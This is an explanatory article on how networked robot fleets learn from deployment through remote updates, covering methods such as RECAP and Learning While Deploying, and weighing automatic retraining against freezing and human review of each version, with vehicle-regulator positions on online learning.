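# Continual learning in networked robots through remote updates: usefulness and safety

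## How networked robots are updated and how they learn in use

A networked robot is a machine that senses and acts in the physical world and exchanges data with remote computers. Humanoids in homes and warehouses are networked robots, as are most self-driving vehicles. A fleet is all the robots that run the same software and get their updates from the same source. The robots send recordings of their work over the network, and the maker sends back remote updates, which change a robot's software, learned model or stored knowledge. Continual learning is learning that continues after installation and makes lasting changes to behaviour. Fleet learning uses the combined experience of many robots to improve one shared program, which is then sent to all of them.

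A robot that learns in use can keep improving at its owner's tasks and in the places where its owner uses it. However, an update sent over the network can change how every robot in the fleet moves before any person has looked at the change.

### One failed grasp, from recording to changed behaviour

Suppose a robot at a warehouse packing station has packed stiff boxes for months and now has to put a new product, a limp plastic pouch, into a carton. The gripper closes on the edge of the pouch, the pouch slips out, and two more attempts fail the same way.

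A learned program called a policy moves the arm. It turns what the robot senses, and its instruction, into movements. The policy is written π(A | o, g; θ), where o is the camera images and joint readings at a given moment, g is the instruction, and A is a short run of movements that the robot carries out before the policy computes the next one. The weights, θ, are the numbers inside the neural network that training adjusts. Many current policies are vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, describe them as general-purpose policies built on a network that has already learned to read images and text.

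The robot records each attempt as an episode containing images, joint readings and movements. In *SOP* (2026), which describes a training system for fleets of two-armed robots, each robot stores the episode locally until the attempt ends, then uploads it to a cloud server. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports on a fleet of up to 96 robots that learned tasks such as packaging phones. A single phone-packaging episode took up 1.58 gigabytes, and each robot produced a new one about every four minutes. Operators marked every episode as a success or a failure and reset the station for the next attempt.

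On the server, a training program mixes the new episodes with older ones and adjusts the weights. Systems differ in how they use a failure such as the dropped pouch. In *SOP*, a person can take over by remote control when the robot is about to fail and complete the grasp, and the corrected movement becomes a training example. The method in *Learning from Fleet Experience* uses no corrections after the initial training. It takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the end of a failed attempt and searches the fleet's successful attempts for stretches with similar images and a similar arm posture. Training then becomes more likely to draw on those stretches. After one robot dropped the pouch, training would use more examples of moments when another robot, with its arm in much the same position, got a pouch into the carton. If no robot in the fleet had ever done this, the method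 would have no successful example to use, and a person would have to demonstrate.

A maker may check the new version before it reaches the warehouse floor. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that validation for high-risk tasks begin in simulation, on test rigs that join real components to a simulator, or in restricted workspaces. It also recommends that makers keep earlier versions available in case they need to go back. A maker can also send the new version to a few robots first. These precautions aren't guaranteed, though. In the algorithm in *SOP*, the step directly after the weight update sends the new policy to all robots.

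The robots in *SOP* fetch a new version of the policy within seconds or tens of seconds, depending on the size of the model. They switch to it between episodes, so the policy never changes halfway through a movement. In *Learning While Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop with 16 robots, and their server sent out the latest policy after every 50 training steps. The 96-robot fleet didn't need to download updates because its policy ran on cloud servers, which received each robot's camera images and sent back movements. A new version there takes effect without changing any files on the robot, so inspecting the robot alone would not reveal the update.

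The gripper closes lower on the next pouch, and the robot puts it in the carton. Every other robot that runs the policy has changed too, including those that have never handled a pouch.

A household robot can learn from chores that a person guides it through remotely. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech news article from SMARTmania, describes how this works for NEO, a household humanoid made by 1X. If NEO cannot do a chore, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset steers the robot through it. The session completes the chore and provides training data for the model that all NEO robots share. 1X promises that the robot works for owners who decline to share data.

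### Why a trained policy gets worse in use

The alternative to this loop is a frozen policy, which does not change in use and which the maker replaces only with a new, separately approved version. According to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), most humanoids work this way today. Developers train the policy beforehand, freeze it and leave it in place for months or years.

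A frozen policy's weights stay the same while its surroundings and the body it controls change, until the conditions of use no longer match those of training. Engineers call this mismatch distribution shift. Nguyen and colleagues trace it to new objects and tasks, users' changing needs, worn parts, and drifting sensors. Some of the mismatch exists from the first day, because no set of training recordings covers every home or shop. Wang and colleagues argue that a fixed collection of demonstrations is likely to miss rare failures in particular.

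Small mismatches can grow when a policy has learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, because it has good examples only for the situations in the recordings. Luo and colleagues explain that if the gripper drifts slightly off the object, it may reach a position that no demonstration covers. The policy may then fail to produce a good movement, and the next error starts from a worse position.

Damage from wear is less visible. *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) models a joint sensor whose zero point has slipped, a common result of wear. If the sensor reads two degrees too high, the motor stops two degrees short of the commanded angle, but the reading matches the command, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the error.

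*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured in simulation how much such changes matter. It varied eleven properties of the robot and its mounting, including camera twist, arm miscalibration and gripper pad wear, each at five levels of severity, while keeping the tasks, objects and instructions fixed. Average success across eight vision-language-action models fell as follows.

| Severity of the hardware change | Success rate |
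|---|---|
| None | 93.2% |
| Level 1 | 91.4% |
| Level 2 | 84.5% |
| Level 3 | 76.7% |
| Level 4 | 59.1% |
| Level 5 | 50.9% |

The lowest level, which represents everyday drift, lowered the success rate by less than two percentage points. Bigger changes, such as a knocked or remounted camera, caused the steep losses. Moving the main camera was the most harmful change and cut success roughly in half at the middle level. The test covered one type of arm and one fault at a time, so it does not show how several small faults together would affect a real machine.

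Broader training before release helps only in part. One of the models had received extra training on altered camera views. When Cui and colleagues moved the camera, it succeeded 78.7% of the time, compared with 59.0% for a related model without that training. But it did hardly better than the related model when they miscalibrated the arm, a fault that leaves the images unchanged. Fixing a miscalibrated arm does not require a policy that learns, however, because a technician can recalibrate it or the maker can send a corrected setting over the network.

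### From shared databases to shared policies

The idea that one robot's experience should help another is older than today's learned policies. It developed in cloud robotics, the field that gives robots access to remote computing and storage. In 2010 the roboticist James Kuffner presented the idea of cloud-enabled humanoid robots at a research workshop. RoboEarth, which the European Union funded from December 2009 to November 2013, built a shared database where robots could store object models, maps and task descriptions for other robots to reuse. In 2013 the project's researchers presented Rapyuta, a companion system that ran robot software on remote computers. In another experiment that year, a PR2 robot used Google's object-recognition service to identify objects before grasping them.

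A RoboEarth robot that encountered the pouch might have looked up a model of it stored by another robot, and an engineer could have read the same entry. Fleet learning instead passes on weights, which a person opening the file would see only as a very long list of numbers. Both methods are still in use. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, treats the choice between them as the field's central question, asking whether makers should ship competence as weights or as separate skills that a robot can call up.

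### Four kinds of remote change

Networked robots can receive very different kinds of updates through the same channel. Agility Robotics, which makes humanoid robots for warehouses and factories, sends them software, configurations, models, calibrations and security credentials over the air, according to *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* (Bogle and Corpuz, 2026). For safety, how a change was produced matters more than how it was delivered.

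The most familiar remote change is new code written by engineers. Gasgoo's *Noetix Robotics Rolls Out OTA V3.2.0 Update for Bumi Robot* (2026) describes a typical example from November 2026. The update let the small humanoid Bumi dance to background music, gave users a switch for its voice responses, and added a routine that stows the robot when its battery drops below 5%. Engineers can state in advance what such a routine should do and test it by draining a battery.

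The behavior of a retrained model is harder to describe in advance. In January 2026, 1X announced a new model for NEO that generates a video of what the robot is about to do and then converts the video into movements (1X, 2026). The company trained it on internet video and adapted it with robot data. The company says the robot can now attempt tasks that had no examples in the training data, such as ironing a shirt. This makes the model attractive, but it also means that nobody can list everything the robot will do, so testers have to try a sample of situations and judge from those. The company's staff still decide what goes into the training and when a version is ready for release.

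Automatic retraining on fleet data also changes the weights, but a program controls the timing. *SOP*, *Learning While Deploying* and *Learning from Fleet Experience* all work this way. Wang and colleagues do it with reinforcement learning, in which training uses the success or failure of each attempt. While the robots are at work, their training adjusts only the part of the network that generates movements, and the part that interprets images and language stays fixed. A fleet retrained automatically may have no single current version to inspect. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots on the same task can run different versions while learning proceeds.

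A robot can also change its behaviour while its weights stay the same. *Teach and Grow* (2026) writes this as θₙ₊₁ = θₙ. Each new task leaves the weights unchanged but adds to the robot's library of skills and its memory of what worked, so the robot retrieves and does different things. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), the library serves many tasks and sessions. Each skill is stored with its program code, the conditions under which it applies and evidence that it worked, and it is added only after it has run successfully without supervision. In *Innata-0* (2026), skills stay frozen while the robot carries out a task, and recordings from that work can alter them only in a later learning cycle. Someone who compared model files before and after such a change would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that the robot behaves as it did before. Skill libraries that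 grow by themselves are still found mostly in research. According to *Weights or Skills?*, the marketplaces that already sell robot skills offer only fixed routines for playback.

Some adaptation belongs in none of these groups because it is temporary, and only changes that persist count as continual learning. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) distinguishes "fast weights", which adjust during deployment while the base model stays fixed, from updated weights that persist into later tasks.

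The failures with the pouch could lead to any of the four remote changes. An engineer might write a rule that slows the gripper for soft packaging. The maker might collect demonstrations with pouches and retrain the model for its next release, or the server might use the failures to update the model automatically within hours. Or the robot might save a short program for scooping pouches up from below, and share it.

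| Remote change | What changes | Where the learning happens | Who normally approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by engineers | Program text and settings | Nowhere; people write the change | The maker's engineers, before release |
| Model retrained by engineers | The policy's weights, in occasional large steps | On the maker's servers, with data that staff select | The maker's staff, version by version |
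| Shared policy retrained automatically | The policy's weights, in frequent small steps | On a central server, while the fleet works | Nobody for the individual version; people approve the training system beforehand |
| Stored memories or skills | What the robot can look up or call; the weights stay the same | On the robot or in a shared library | Usually an automatic check on each new entry |

For automatic retraining and for stored skills, the last column describes research systems, whose robots generally worked with operators close at hand.

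### Where people stand in the loop

Many people can take part in a learning loop that still releases changes none of them has examined. Luo and colleagues treat whether experience changes the robot and who makes each decision as separate questions. A robot can learn while people demonstrate, correct, reset and approve.

People can take part at five points. They can label outcomes, as the operators did when they marked each phone-packaging attempt a success or a failure. They can correct the robot by taking over its arms. They can choose the training data, although this is easy to automate. *SOP* gives every task equal weight and uses a formula to set the share of fresh recordings between 20% and 80%, based on the remaining training error on new and old data. People can also approve the release, then watch the robots afterwards, ready to stop them or restore an earlier version.

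Human review means only the fourth of these, a person's decision, based on evidence, to approve a particular change before robots in use receive it. The other kinds of work are valuable, but they involve the wrong version of the policy or happen too late. A label or a correction is a judgement on what the old policy did, so it cannot show how the new policy will behave after training on thousands of such judgements at once. Monitoring does cover the new policy, but only once it is already controlling the robot.

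An update is therefore "not reviewed by people" if nobody made that decision about that version, even if people did other work in the loop. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, 96 robots each finished an episode about every four minutes, so the operators would have had to judge about 24 attempts a minute. Even so, the training procedure put new versions into use without a person judging any of those versions. A manager who approves the training system in advance has approved a process without seeing the versions it later produces. An acceptance test is an automatic check that a changed policy must pass before release. If passing the test is enough to release the policy, no person has reviewed it, even if people wrote the whole test.

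## The case for letting deployed robots learn continuously

Developers who want robots to keep learning after installation argue that no one can record in advance everything a robot will encounter. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot that has practised making tea, juice and cocktails in a laboratory, then moves into a home where the counter is slightly higher, the fruit has different shapes and the cocktail shaker is transparent. As the robot works there, it records what its training set lacked, including its own failures with the shaker.

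Deployed robots can also provide a different kind of data from demonstrations, namely recordings of their own attempts. *π\*0.6* (2025), an article from Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose robot policies, explains that imitating demonstrations can fairly easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but very rarely every time. To keep small errors from growing, a robot needs practice in the positions where those errors leave it. Imitation also ties the robot's speed and robustness to those of the people who steered it. The company expects demonstrations to keep introducing new behaviours and robots to perfect them through their own attempts, "potentially the largest source of data", perhaps beyond what people can do.

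The case for continuous learning is strongest for a fleet, because one robot encounters only a small part of the world. Wang and colleagues argue that many robots together come across the rare failures, odd objects and lucky recoveries that a single robot might not see for years, and that a shared policy lets every robot use what any one of them learns. A better policy makes it worthwhile to install more robots, which gather more experience. Wang and colleagues call this loop a data flywheel.

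For a long time, the obstacle to continuous learning was practical. Reinforcement learning from deployed robots has only recently begun to work at scale, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

### Fleets that asked people for help

Earlier fleets learned mainly from people who helped robots when they got stuck. Elon Musk's 2016 statements about Tesla's Autopilot popularized the phrase "fleet learning", according to Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023). By the early 2020s, Waymo, Zoox and Amazon all had remote staff who could help a robot in difficulty. Ryan Hoque and colleagues formalized this practice as Interactive Fleet Learning in *Fleet-DAgger* (2022).

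In their scheme, M people look after N robots, where N can be ten or more times M. Each robot computes a priority score for how badly it needs help, and an allocation rule sends the available people to the robots with high scores. The person steers the robot through the difficulty over the Internet. The recording becomes training data for the policy that all the robots share, so requests for help should become rarer.

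Hoque and colleagues compare allocation rules by their "return on human effort":

(M / N) × (total reward earned by all robots) / (1 + total human actions)

Reward is a number that measures how well the robots do their task. A fleet that earns the same reward with half the human help scores about twice as high. The researchers compared five allocation rules in simulation, with 100 robots and ten programs standing in for human helpers. They also ran a physical test with four robot arms in two laboratories about a kilometre apart. The arms pushed cubes to target positions, and two people at a third site took over by keyboard on request. The physical results roughly followed the trends in the simulations.

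This early work already had the main parts of today's systems: a shared policy, remote help and learning from every robot's mistakes. Its robots learned by imitating their human helpers, so they made little use of attempts in which nobody stepped in. The two methods below also use the robots' unaided attempts, including the bad ones.

### RECAP

Physical Intelligence published RECAP, short for "RL [reinforcement learning] with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies", in November 2025. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) first trained a vision-language-action model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, then on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso. The robot then attempted the task. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert took over by remote control to correct a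 mistake.

Training the policy to copy all these recordings would teach it to repeat its mistakes, so the training program has to separate good movements from bad ones. The success mark alone is too coarse for this because it doesn't show which movement caused a failure. For example, the robot might pick up the portafilter, the handled metal filter that holds the ground coffee, at a slightly wrong angle and later be unable to lock it into the machine because of that grasp.

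To find such mistakes, RECAP trains a second network called a value function, written V. The reward is −1 for every step the robot takes, with a large extra penalty at the end of a failed attempt. V predicts the total reward still to come, given the current images and the instruction. If the robot is on course to succeed in 4,000 more steps, V is −4,000. If it is heading for failure, V is much lower. (The real system rescales these numbers to lie between −1 and 0.)

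The quality of a movement is its advantage, meaning how much better things went than V had predicted:

advantage = reward over the next 50 steps + V after those steps − V before them

Suppose a robot is predicted to need 4,000 more steps. If it makes a clean grasp and the prediction 50 steps later is 3,900, the advantage is −50 − 3,900 + 4,000 = +50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. After a crooked grasp, the prediction might instead be 4,100, which gives an advantage of −150. The crooked grasp is therefore scored negatively when it happens, before the robot reaches the machine.

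The program next gives each movement a text label, "Advantage: positive" if its advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" if not. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the new data counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they lowered the share to about 10% because the policy already succeeded often but worked slowly. The program always labels human corrections as positive, on the assumption that experts make good corrections.

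The policy then trains on both good and bad recordings, with the label as an extra input. When the robot goes back to work, its input always includes "Advantage: positive", so the policy produces the kind of movement that received that label. The bad recordings remain useful because the network learns from them what to avoid. π0.7, a later model in the same series, uses low-quality recordings in a related way, by training with notes about each episode and images of intermediate goals, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models*.

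In theory, if the advantages are correct, a policy built this way earns at least as much reward on average as the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the recordings. In practice, V is only an estimate, so the advantages may be wrong. Amin and colleagues also found that starting each round of training from the original pretrained model, instead of the latest one, prevented the policy from drifting over several rounds.

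They tested RECAP on two-armed robots, with these results:

| Task | Time limit | Attempts collected for training | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 300 unaided per round, two rounds | Throughput up 50%; success above 90% |
| Folding varied laundry, scored on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450 unaided, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
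| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 unaided, 429 with corrections, one round | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Assembling, labelling and stacking boxes | 600 seconds | 600 unaided and 360 with corrections per round, two rounds | Throughput doubled; about 90% success at folding and labelling |

Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour, so it rises when the robot works faster or fails less often. The gains are each final policy's improvement over one that had learned from demonstrations but not yet from its own attempts at the task. The final success rate reached the 90% range on every task except varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. Part of the box test took place in a factory, where the robot assembled boxes for chocolates.

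Amin and colleagues also tested whether RECAP could correct one specific mistake. They laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the earlier policy to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of learning, the policy folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. In the main text, they attribute this result to the robot's own practice alone, without human corrections. However, their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it isn't clear how much of the result came from practice.

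Amin and colleagues say that the system is not fully autonomous, because people supplied demonstrations, judged the quality of each attempt, took over when the robot went wrong and reset the scene afterwards. The system also did not learn continuously in the strict sense. The researchers collected a batch of attempts, retrained the model and repeated the process, a choice they made "out of convenience". This cycle leaves a pause between training and use in which somebody could examine the new version.

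### Learning While Deploying

Wang and colleagues, from the robot maker AgiBot and its research partners, argue that a fleet adapts slowly to changing conditions when data collection, training and deployment happen in turn. Learning While Deploying, their spring 2026 paper, describes a system in which training continues on a central server while the robots work. The system also uses one policy for all the tasks, whereas Amin and colleagues trained a specialist for each.

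The first stage, training before deployment, uses a fixed dataset of 652.5 hours of recordings. Human demonstrations make up 336.6 hours, and attempts by earlier policies make up 128 hours. The other 187.9 hours are "play data", in which people deliberately explored the ways a task can go wrong. About a third of the dataset shows failure. An ordinary imitation policy learns only from the demonstrations and serves as a fixed reference for everything that follows.

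**Judging the movements.** A network called the critic estimates how good a short run of movements is in a given situation. The run covers 30 control steps, or one second. The only reward is 1 at the end of a successful attempt, so the critic's estimate is roughly the chance of eventual success, marked down the longer success takes. It learns by working backwards. The target for each run is

target = reward during the run + γᴴ × (value of the situation at its end)

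where H is the number of control steps in the run and γ, set at 0.9999, slightly reduces the value of later success. A successful end raises the estimate for the last second, which then raises the estimate for the second before it, and so on back to the first grasp.

The difficult part is estimating the value of the situation at the end. The store contains clumsy and skilful movements from similar situations, made by different people and policies. Suppose half the recorded movements from some position have an estimated value of 0.9 and half have 0.1. Averaging them to 0.5 hides the fact that robots have already used a good way forward. Wang and colleagues therefore use distributional value learning, in which a network predicts the whole spread of values and the program reads off a chosen point in it, called a quantile. In this example, the 0.6 quantile is 0.9. The program picks a lower, more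 cautious quantile when the spread is wide, because a wide spread means greater uncertainty. When the researchers replaced this method with one that learns a single number directly, the average score on the long tasks fell from 0.91 to 0.78.

**Changing the policy.** The critic's estimates then reshape the reference policy. The target for the new policy is

π*(a | s) ∝ π_β(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

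- s is the situation: the camera images, the joint readings and the instruction.
- a is a possible run of movements.
- π_β(a | s) is the probability that the reference policy would choose a in situation s.
- Q(s, a) is the critic's estimate of how good that choice is.
- exp is the exponential function, which turns a higher Q into a larger multiplier.
- λ, called the temperature, sets how strongly the critic counts. A small λ gives it more influence.
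- π*(a | s) is the probability of choosing a under the improved policy.
- ∝ means "proportional to". After the multiplication, all the probabilities are scaled so that they add up to one.

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to grasp a teapot by its handle or its rim, and the critic rates these grasps 0.9 and 0.3. Wang and colleagues set λ at 2, which makes the handle grasp exp(0.6 / 2), or about 1.35, times as likely as the rim grasp. If these were the only options, the robot would choose the handle 57% of the time. With λ at 0.1, the handle grasp would be about 400 times as likely. The small preference at λ = 2 still matters because a four-minute task contains some 240 such choices.

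The reference policy also constrains what the robot learns. If it gives a movement zero probability, multiplication leaves that probability at zero, however highly the critic rates the movement. This holds exactly only for the formula, which the network controlling the robot approximates. The reference policy is also based on demonstrations that show how people did the tasks but don't mark which movements are unsafe.

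No computer can evaluate the formula for every possible sequence of movements. The policy generates movements by starting from random noise and refining it in many small steps. A technique called adjoint matching uses the critic's scores to compute a small correction for each step, and the policy learns those corrections.

**Learning from the fleet.** The second stage used 16 two-armed robots, four on grocery tasks and three on each of four longer tasks. Each robot uploaded its attempts to a shared replay buffer, a store of recordings used for training. The training program took about half its examples from this new store and half from the old one. In a timed eight-hour run, an attempt typically became available for training 41 seconds after it finished, and a new policy typically reached a robot 38 seconds after the server released it.

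In the main experiment, the fleet worked for four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of new recordings. The grocery tasks were restocking shelves, correcting misplaced items, and handling goods in a freezer and an open cooler. The other four tasks were brewing Gongfu tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes into a box, and each took three to five minutes. The table gives average scores, and its grocery column averages the four scores that Wang and colleagues report.

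| Training method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Imitation with human corrections added | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP, adapted to one policy for all tasks | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning While Deploying, first stage only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning While Deploying, both stages | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Wang and colleagues describe the last figure as an average success rate of 95%, but it combines two kinds of score. Each grocery attempt counted as either a success or a failure. On the long tasks, evaluators gave each step one point for a clean success, half a point for a minor flaw or a single retry, and nothing for failure. A robot that did seven of eight tea-making steps perfectly and failed the last would score 0.875 without finishing the job. The long tasks also took about 24 seconds less on average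 than with the imitation policy.

Most of the improvement came before any live learning. Better use of existing recordings, including those of failures, raised the average score from 0.76 to 0.88. A manufacturer could get that gain while still freezing and reviewing every version. The four hours of learning during deployment added the rest and helped most on the long tasks, where the score rose from 0.79 to 0.91.

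Even this second gain could come from the robots' 60 hours of new experience, the rapid updates, or both. Wang and colleagues did not train their own method on the same 60 hours in a single batch, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rapid updates. The comparison with RECAP doesn't isolate it either, because RECAP not only learned in batches but also used a different training method and did not have the same store of earlier failures.

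People recorded the demonstrations, deliberately explored failures, took over from a robot when they judged it necessary, and scored the results. Not every such system needs human corrections. The 96-robot fleet in *Learning from Fleet Experience* improved without them, though its training still used the outcome of each attempt.

### Results from customers' sites

Research groups choose their own tasks, so it matters whether robots' experience also helps in paid work. Physical Intelligence (2026) published reports from two companies that use its models. Weave's robots fold laundry in a San Francisco laundromat and other businesses. When Physical Intelligence added recordings from these robots to the general training of its π0.6 model, missed grasps fell by 42% and interventions by remote staff fell by 50%. Ultra's robots pack online orders in customers' warehouses. One worked a full shift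 at 96.4% autonomy, and adding Ultra's recordings to the general training increased the number of items packed per hour.

These are the companies' own figures, and the reports give little detail about how they were measured, but they support the central claim that recordings from robots at work make the shared model better at that work. Each company compared versions of a model that Physical Intelligence had trained and then supplied, and neither attributes its gains to a policy that changed while the robots were working. Both used supervised training, not RECAP. Ultra says that its staff step in when the model has trouble, and that these interventions produce data for the next version. Customers can therefore benefit from fleet data when updates come as occasional new versions, which allows a review before each one.

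### Unitree's plan to automate the engineering

Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, hopes to automate a different part of the process. Engineers now collect data, train models and adjust a robot's behaviour for each new skill, and they may have to redo the work when the robot moves from the laboratory to another setting. At a company conference in Hangzhou in October 2026, Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, presented Unitree Rehearsal, a project to have AI take over much of this work.

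Xataka's *La carrera entre China y EEUU por los humanoides* describes a loop in which AI agents search for research papers, write control code, and test and train with it in simulation. The best results are verified before use on real robots. A separate evaluation system then scores the outcome, with human input when necessary, and the score guides the next round. Wang Xingxing expects that having more robots in the field will provide more real-world data and so improve the loop.

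News reports differ on how much human work will remain. TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* describes robots that improve "without any input from human engineers". According to Báo Mới's *Robot hình người sắp biết tự viết mã, tự cải thiện*, people can still assess performance and give feedback under the present plan, and full automation is the eventual goal. The feedback could include deciding whether a new skill is fit for release, but neither Xataka nor Báo Mới mentions this.

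The project is also at an early stage. Xataka calls it closer to a proof of concept, with its efficiency and real-world success still to be shown. At a forum the following month, Wang Xingxing acknowledged that automated self-improvement had advanced more slowly in robotics than in large AI models (Global Times, *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before*, 2026). Wang added that Unitree could manage 10,000 robots for testing and evaluation, and predicted that the automated loop would then speed up "like a snowball". Testing on that scale could find faults before a change reaches customers' robots, so automated improvement need not rely on those robots for testing.

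### Whether anyone needs to approve an update

These groups argue that robots should learn from experience while in use, and Wang and colleagues add that they should do so quickly. None of the groups makes the further claim that robots should receive updates without a person's approval, and the two main papers hardly discuss the question.

Neither paper describes a release check. In RECAP's published procedure, the policy from one round of training goes straight to collecting data for the next. Amin and colleagues measured how successive versions performed, but as a research result, and they name no score a version had to reach before running on a robot. In Learning While Deploying, the server sends out the latest policy after a fixed number of training steps, whatever its quality. Wang and colleagues mention no acceptance test, initial trial on a few robots, or human approval. These procedures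 are reasonable for supervised experiments, but they leave open how a company should release updates to robots in people's homes.

This work can still support a serious argument for the stronger view. The whole live-learning run lasted four hours, so a reviewer who needed a day would be approving a version the fleet had already replaced. The reviewer could not read the weights and would have to run trials, but a working fleet already runs far more trials than any review team could. While robots wait for approval, they keep making mistakes that an update on the server could already correct.

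This argument works only if improvement over many updates means that each update is safe to use. The RECAP box-assembly results give reason to doubt this, because throughput fell after the first round of learning and doubled only after the second. Slower box folding does little harm, but the drop shows that a method with a good overall record can produce a version that is worse in some respect than the one before.

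The rewards used in training are also narrow, since in both methods they depend on whether the robot finishes the task and how soon. A robot that knocks someone's hand aside and then completes the job earns the same reward as one that waits for the hand to move, unless an operator steps in or marks the attempt as a failure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their learning method does not explicitly model safety during execution. Operators in their experiment could take over from a robot that was going wrong, but there may be nobody able to do so in a customer's kitchen.

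## The case for freezing each version until people have reviewed it

The first reason to freeze each version until people have reviewed it is that safety tests are evidence about the version tested. Suppose a kitchen robot running version 12 of its policy never strikes anyone in thousands of trials around people. If a server then retrains the policy on the past week's recordings and sends out the result, customers' robots will run version 13, which nobody has tried near a person.

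The old test results keep some value, because version 13 was developed from version 12 and most of its movements are probably much the same, but it is hard to find out which ones have changed. When an engineer changes code, a colleague can read the changed lines, work out which functions they affect and retest those. Retraining can shift a great many weights slightly, and nobody can tell by reading the weights whether training on limp pouches has also changed how close the arm passes to a hand. Amin and colleagues discovered that their box-folding robots had got worse after one round of RECAP only because they measured performance each round.

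Learning can continue while the robots' version is frozen, because the robots can keep recording and the server can keep training new candidates. A candidate reaches the robots only after human review.

### What a stable version makes easier

Some faults are too rare for any test before release to catch, so the maker finds them only by watching robots at work. A fleet of 100 robots that each work ten hours a day builds up 90,000 robot-hours on a single version in 90 days. A fault that makes the arm lurch once in 10,000 hours would appear about nine times, enough for engineers to notice a pattern. With a new version every day, each version gets only 1,000 robot-hours, and about nine in ten of the versions with that fault would be replaced before it appeared. The engineers might still count nine lurches over 90 days, but they would struggle to tell whether one fault had persisted or different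 versions had different faults.

Accident investigators have a similar problem. To find out why a robot hurt someone, they need to run the same policy in the same situation, but robots in a fleet that retrains itself may be running different versions. Saving every version and logging which robots ran it would solve much of this problem without a freeze. Investigators would still need new tests to find out whether the fault remains in the version the fleet runs now.

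Reviewing each version before release makes a particular person accountable for deciding that the evidence for it is good enough, and an injured customer or a court can ask to see that evidence. If versions are released automatically, the most recent human decision is the approval of the training system, perhaps months earlier. The maker may be legally liable either way, but with automatic release nobody has weighed the risk of that particular version before it reaches a kitchen.

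A pause before release also gives people a chance to catch corrupted training data, which can come from an attacker, a careless operator or a faulty sensor. RECAP, for example, always labels human corrections as good movements. If an operator habitually swung the arm too close to a colleague while making corrections, the policy would learn to do the same. Freezing doesn't keep bad recordings out of the training data, so the pause helps only if the maker uses it to look for them. Even then, a reviewer may miss them, because the 96-robot fleet described earlier would produce about 11,500 attempts in an eight-hour shift, far more than anyone could watch.

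### What vehicle regulators have said about learning in use

Among networked robots, cars have the most developed rules on remote updates. In much of the world, makers need type approval before they can sell a car. An authority examines a sample vehicle and the maker's documents, and its approval then covers every vehicle of that type, which makes sense only if the vehicles are alike.

If ten thousand cars each learned from their own owner's journeys, they would become ten thousand different products, and the approved sample would no longer represent them. In February 2021, when a United Nations working party on automated vehicles discussed Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021), an expert from the European car suppliers' association, CLEPA, named continuous learning in individual vehicles, as opposed to the fleet,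 as an issue for regulators to address. Fleet learning avoids these differences between cars because all the vehicles can receive the same policy, although that policy still changes after approval.

Carmakers accepted the need for approval early on. In September 2022, the working party considered *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper from FIA, the international federation of motoring organizations. The expert from OICA, the carmakers' association, agreed with FIA about online learning, in which a system learns while in use. The OICA expert also supported the working party's view that a new version of AI software relevant to a vehicle's approval needs its own approval before deployment. The expert from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, said that makers should freeze and test software that uses AI before deploying it. The United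 States' expert questioned whether AI needed regulating at all.

The fullest exchange came in May 2023, over CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023). France's expert welcomed the principle that makers should validate software and then freeze it, and said AI poses difficulties because it can change over time and its results may not be repeatable. The ITU expert advised the working party to consider a general ban on online learning in automotive products. OICA's expert called poisoned (corrupted) training data a major issue.

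The ITU expert also warned that updates to map data could harm the performance of driver assistance and automated driving. A new map can change where a car slows down or turns even if every weight in its driving policy stays the same. A rule that froze only the weights would not cover map updates or new entries in a robot's skill library.

In June 2024, the working party's parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, adopted guidance that did not include the general ban. The guidance, *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), was published by UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. It recommends that makers validate AI systems before deployment and that updates to AI functions not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. The word "significantly" allows small changes, so somebody has to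 decide whether a change is small, which is hard to do for a retrained network without testing it.

By 2026, GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, had summarized a document on AI in automotive safety systems. According to the summary, these systems do not learn incrementally in the field. Retraining produces a new version, and the maker must then repeat verification (checking the system against its specification), validation (checking that it does its job in real conditions) and assessment, and release the new version as a controlled software update. The summary describes how regulated safety systems work today, which does not in itself prohibit learning in the field.

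### What UN Regulation 156 requires of an update

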